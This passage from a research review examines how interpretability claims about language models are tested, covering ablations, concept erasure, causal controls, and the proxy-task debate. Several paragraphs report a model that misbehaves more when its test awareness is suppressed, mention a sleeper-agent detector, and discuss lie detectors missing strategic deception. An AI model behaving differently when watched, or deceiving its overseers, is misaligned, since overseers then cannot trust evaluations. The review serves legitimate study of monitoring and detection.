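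The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect, because their score measures how much a head helps with few-shot tasks, whereas the induction score measures only where a head attends. Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads and tested the ablations on separate tasks, so the result isn't circular. But heads chosen for their effect on one set of few-shot tasks still have an advantage on another set.

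Yin and Steinhardt disagree with Olsson and colleagues partly because of how in-context learning is defined. When Yin and Steinhardt measured the difference in loss between early and late tokens instead of few-shot accuracy, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. Induction heads can therefore help a model predict ordinary text from its context while adding little to its ability to learn a task from examples.

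The effect of disabling induction heads also depends on the task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences. Disabling all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and severely weakened one with 3 billion, while disabling an equal number of other heads had little effect. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) compared induction heads with heads that attend to the previous token. On ordinary few-shot prompts, disabling induction heads did more harm. When none of the examples had the same label as the question, so the model couldn't copy the answer, disabling previous-token heads did more harm.

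Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through the training of seven models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to improve around the time induction heads appeared and kept improving afterwards, so function-vector heads can't explain the earliest gains. Many heads that became function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which later declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

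One suggestion is that induction heads may be a simpler stage that helps a model develop function-vector heads, but some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Another possibility is that the heads that seem to change take on additional jobs, so their attention becomes less typical of induction. But if function-vector heads depended on combining induction with something else, disabling those with low induction scores should do little harm, and doing so caused a great deal of harm.

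The evidence that induction heads are a simpler stage in the development of function-vector heads is that they appear earlier in training. The 2022 evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning also relied on timing. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see how this affects the development of function-vector heads. If function-vector heads still formed at the usual time, induction heads would not be a necessary step.

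## Which experiment each kind of claim needs

The training experiment that Yin and Steinhardt propose would not test whether a trained model uses its induction heads, or whether those heads are enough for few-shot learning. Each of these claims needs its own experiment and comparison.

| Claim | Experiment | Comparison | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property is decodable here | Train a probe and test it on new examples | Random labels, and test data without the property's usual correlates | Probes read verb tense from networks that had no use for it |
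| The model uses it | Change the part of the activations that carries it and measure the behaviour | The same change to random directions or components, equal in number and size | Amnesic probing: BERT predicted words just as well without the phrase boundaries that probes could read |
| The model needs it | Remove every copy, wherever the model could keep or rebuild it | Equally large random removals | Backup attention heads took over from a disabled head |
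| It is enough to produce the behaviour | Restore or insert it in a run that lacks it | Inserting something unrelated of the same size | Causal tracing: restoring middle-layer activations brought back "Seattle" |
| This word produced the prediction | Delete the word, or cut the connection from it | Deleting other words, or cutting other connections | Very different attention weights gave the same prediction |
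| This feature does what its name suggests | Amplify it and read what the model writes | Random features, amplified equally | A feature active on business text promoted words about war |
| This direction is the best one for steering | Push along it at several strengths | Other directions with the same side effect | Probe directions usually steered less well than mean differences |
| These weights store the knowledge | Change them, then retrain briefly to see whether the knowledge returns | Equally many weights elsewhere, with the same effort | Edits to random heads often made Alpaca-7B as truthful as edits to selected ones |
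| This is the best place to edit | Edit at every candidate place, tuning each edit separately | All the other candidates | Tracing barely predicted where edits to a fact would work |
| This signal is a good detector | Test its predictions on new kinds of data | Cheaper detectors | A simple direction exposed a sleeper agent with an AUROC above 99% |

Decodability is the easiest claim to support because it requires only that some probe of the allowed type predicts the property. Quite different probes may do so. When Liu sorted wrong medical answers into three types, probe weights and mean differences gave clearly different directions but were about equally accurate (51.2% and 51.5%, where chance is 33.3%). Finding one good probe therefore doesn't show which direction to change in the next experiment.

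For claims about use, necessity and sufficiency, Barez and colleagues propose scores that a researcher should compare with those of random components of the same size. Let M be the model's average performance on the behaviour and S the components in question:

necessity = 1 − M(S ablated) / M(normal)

sufficiency = M(everything except S ablated) / M(normal)

specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / sum of |effects| on all the behaviours tested

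The necessity and specificity scores are easy to misread. Suppose a model chooses between singular and plural verbs with 98% accuracy, and removing S reduces it to guessing, at 50%. S's necessity score is 1 − 50/98, or 0.49, although none of the ability is left. Specificity depends on which other behaviours the researcher tests. If removing S lowers accuracy by 48 points on the verb task and by 12 points on each of two other tasks, specificity is 48/72, or 0.67. With six such other tasks, it would be 48/120, or 0.40.

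The sufficiency score is much more demanding than causal tracing, because it requires S to produce the behaviour with everything else ablated. A low necessity score doesn't show that the model can do without the property, since the model may have another copy of it.

### Stating the claim exactly

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify three things before drawing a causal conclusion. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question, such as the change in refusal rate when a certain direction is removed. The intervention class is the set of changes the researcher allows, such as removing a direction at one layer. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that fit the resulting evidence equally well.

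They illustrate the equivalence class with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Someone who can only look at the filings and weigh them can't tell which is which, but someone with a magnet can. Similarly, a new kind of intervention may distinguish between explanations that had fitted the evidence equally well.

If changing a set of components changes the output, the researcher has found one way to influence the behaviour, but not necessarily the only one. Calling that set "the mechanism" also implies that no other set would have the same effect. To show that, the researcher has to search for alternatives.

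Joshi and colleagues had a language model compare 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Of the 185 claims it could score, 53.5% used wording that could imply stronger evidence than the method provides. The figure is uncertain. It fell to 47.0% when they excused conventional phrases such as "the circuit", and to 41.9% when the same model repeated the work with a fixed prompt. Seven language models agreed only moderately about how strong each claim was. Joshi and colleagues also told annotators to treat "encodes" as one of the strongest words a paper can use, but their checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. They stress that the result concerns wording and doesn't mean the findings are wrong.

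### One claim from start to finish

The choice of method can affect the result when testing whether a language model uses part of speech at layer 6 to predict the next word. In the layer-by-layer comparison on BERT in *LEACE*, the harm from INLP peaked at layer 6, but the harm from LEACE did not. The random control removed only 18 directions, far fewer than INLP did, so the peak may reflect how much INLP removed at that layer rather than a need for part of speech.

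The researcher first has to make the claim precise. A model predicting the next word hasn't seen that word yet, so the relevant parts of speech are those of the words it has already read. "At layer 6" could mean that layer 6 itself reads the information, or that the information is in the residual stream at that point and a later layer reads it. To test the first meaning, the researcher erases part of speech only from the copy of the stream that layer 6 takes as input. To test the second, the researcher erases it from the stream itself, so that later layers lose it too. Here the claim is that layer 6 reads part of speech, and the estimand is the average rise in next-word loss, in bits, beyond the rise from an equally large control erasure.

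The researcher writes down predictions before running the experiment. One might be that erasing part-of-speech information will raise the loss by at least 0.02 bits per word more than the controls do, with the largest increase after words such as "the", which strongly limit what can follow. Another is the effect of changing one part of speech into another. A likely next word after "The hunt" is "was", and after "They hunt" it might be "deer", so giving the noun "hunt" the activation pattern of a verb should make "deer" more likely and "was" less likely.

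These predictions call for two interventions, erasing part of speech and swapping it, which fail in different ways. LEACE removes only information that a linear classifier can read. In one set of results in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), classifiers still identified the erased attribute 84.5% of the time after LEACE, compared with 88.0% before and 50% by chance. Those classifiers were presumably non-linear, and a model's own layers are non-linear too. So if erasure doesn't change the model's behavior, the model may still have enough information about part of speech to work as before.

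Swapping avoids this problem by giving the model a definite wrong value, but it may produce activations that no ordinary text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This is sometimes harmless, but it can switch on parts of the network that are normally inactive. If erasure and swapping both have the predicted effect, a flaw in the method is less likely to explain either result.

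Several controls are needed:

- Random directions, equal in number to those the erasure removes. In a large activation they may carry much less variation than the part-of-speech directions, so the researcher should also try random changes that move the activations equally far.
- An irrelevant property. The researcher can give every distinct word a random tag, as Hewitt and Liang did for probes, and erase those tags instead. This removes information about which word it is, but not about grammar in particular.
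- An intervention that is known to work, run with the same code, as Liu did by steering refusal.

If the researcher judges the result by its rank among random erasures, ten random erasures are too few, because the real one would rank first of the eleven by luck 9% of the time. With nineteen random erasures, this falls to 5%.

A dose-response curve shows whether the effect grows with the size of the change. If r(h) is the activation after a complete erasure, the researcher can erase a fraction α of the property:

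h(α) = h − α(h − r(h))

At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 the erasure is complete. If layer 6 uses part of speech, the loss should generally rise with α, while the controls should stay close to the baseline. The rise needn't be steady, because if the model holds several copies of the information, the loss might not increase until most of it is gone. For swapping, the researcher moves the activation step by step from the noun average to the verb average. An effect that appears only far beyond the verb average would be weak evidence about how the model handles real verbs.

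To look for side effects, the researcher measures something that shouldn't depend on part of speech. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) erased syntax from translation models, then tested whether a simple classifier could still translate single content words from English to Japanese, a task that needs no syntax. The classifier's performance dropped only slightly. For a next-word model, the researcher could similarly test whether it still recalls a name from earlier in the text.

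The sample size follows from the smallest effect that matters. Suppose the extra loss varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.2 bits, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting an average of 0.02 bits at the 5% significance level. The number of documents required is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 / 0.02)² = 784

Documents are the right unit because words within one document aren't independent. The researcher should also fit the erasure and measure its effect on separate sets of text. Belrose and colleagues used about 4.2 million tokens for each step when they erased part of speech from every layer.

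The researcher can now decide in advance how to read each outcome.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Erasure and swapping both have the predicted effects, and the controls don't | Good evidence that layer 6 uses part of speech |
| Neither does more than the controls, although the intervention known to work succeeds and non-linear probes confirm the erasure | The claim fails, at least for effects of the size the experiment could detect |
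| Erasure raises the loss, but recalling names suffers just as much | The erasure probably removed other information |
| Erasure does nothing, but swapping shifts the next word as predicted | Undecided: the model may have a second copy, or the swap may have switched on an inactive pathway |
| Erasing from the stream has an effect, but erasing only from layer 6's input doesn't | Later layers use part of speech, so the claim about layer 6 is unsupported |

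Finally, the researcher should repeat the experiment at the other layers. If the effect is the same at all of them, the original claim may be true, but layer 6 is not special.

### One effect, many explanations

Even if a claim passed all these tests, there would be competing explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted them in a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested every subnetwork by removing the rest of the network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. The neurons of each subnetwork could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average.

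They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for neurons that might carry out their steps. They tested each match with an interchange intervention, which copies part of the activation from one input's run into another's and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. In total, 159 matches passed every test, including some for each algorithm, so these causal tests could not determine which algorithm the network used or where.

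The median number of interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. A language model does many things with the same weights, so it may be more constrained than these toy networks. But Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid subnetworks in the last layers of a network that told handwritten zeros from ones.

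The number of explanations also depends on the intervention class. In an interchange intervention, the researcher chooses which part of the activation stands for a given step, usually considering only linear directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network can match any algorithm perfectly. They reached 100% accuracy on interchange tests with untrained language models whose weights were random. Perfect accuracy is therefore uninformative unless the researcher states which functions the search could use. Requiring linear directions avoids the problem but assumes that the network stores information linearly.

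A search for the right directions can also find a mechanism that the model never uses. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models and made sure the pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt. They then used distributed alignment search, which trains a set of directions until swapping them produces the expected answer. When the search ran with the planted pathways present, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps on a gender task worked mainly through those pathways. The experiment shows that this kind of search readily exploits such pathways, but not how common they are in ordinary models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) suggests copying the complete activation as a check, because that leaves a dormant pathway inactive. An effect that appears only when the researcher copies a selected part of the activation probably isn't one the network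 produces itself.

Makelov and colleagues warned that intervening on selected directions can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how a model works. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the resulting explanations still serve their purpose, which is to let researchers predict and control the model. On that view, researchers can accept several explanations if they want to control the model, but not if they want to know how it normally works.

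### Whether a working proxy is enough

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, argues more broadly that methods should be judged by whether they work. The company's interpretability team had given up on nearly complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now chooses a real objective and measures progress on a proxy task, a test that can be run on current models and should track the objective. A method that succeeds on a good proxy task has been useful, even if no one can give a full causal account of it.

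Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Misbehaviour on the existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become better at noticing that it was being tested. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. To interpret this result, they needed the causal claim that subtracting the vector reduces awareness of testing and doesn't cause misbehaviour in some other way. Subtracting random vectors of the same size can help check this. They didn't need to know how the model recognises a test.

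Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is evidence about the real objective only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy and fail later. The two sides are closer than this suggests, since *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also warns against trusting a proxy too far. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception. That paper recommends testing on different data and regularly asking how the proxy could diverge from the objective.

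Both sides also cite probes built from SAE features. Google DeepMind's team had expected these probes to hold up better on new kinds of data because people can interpret them. They mostly didn't, which the team took as a reason to work less on SAEs. Joshi and colleagues attribute the result to a failure to pin down which features should carry over, and argue that their framework could have predicted it. This explanation came after the fact, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework by predicting failures in advance. So far, the proxy task has the better record here because it exposed the problem, but researchers can't use it to predict where a probe that has passed will fail next.

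### When prediction is enough

The pragmatic view is most convincing for detectors. Someone who only wants a probe to flag cases, as with the sleeper-agent detector, doesn't need to know whether the model uses the signal. Joshi and colleagues agree in practice, since they include a 2026 study of probes for monitoring Google's Gemini models among their examples of claims that match the evidence. The study describes how well the probes perform and where they fail to generalise, without claiming to explain the model.

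Liu tried such a detector on medical questions after steering failed to correct the model's errors. A probe estimated whether each answer was right, so that the system could withhold doubtful answers. The probe's AUROC was 0.716 on held-out questions but fell to 0.610 on an independent test set. Liu attributes most of the drop to a difference in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Liu also chose the probe's layer by its score on the held-out questions, which would make 0.716 somewhat optimistic.

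On the independent test set, the probe scored 0.041 higher than the best of five simpler measures of the model's uncertainty, which scored 0.569. That lead is less than half of the 0.106 the probe's score fell between the two sets of questions. The test on new data was therefore more informative than another experiment on the probe's causal role would have been.

A direction that a model uses causally won't necessarily make a good detector either. The refusal direction that Aziz and colleagues studied affected refusals, but harmful requests in Yoruba and Khmer scored lower on it than those in English, so a detector with a cut-off chosen on English requests would miss more of them.

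The choice of cut-off matters even more when the events are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. A second check that takes more time or compute might handle 10,000 false alarms, but a system that blocked users automatically would need a far lower false-alarm rate.
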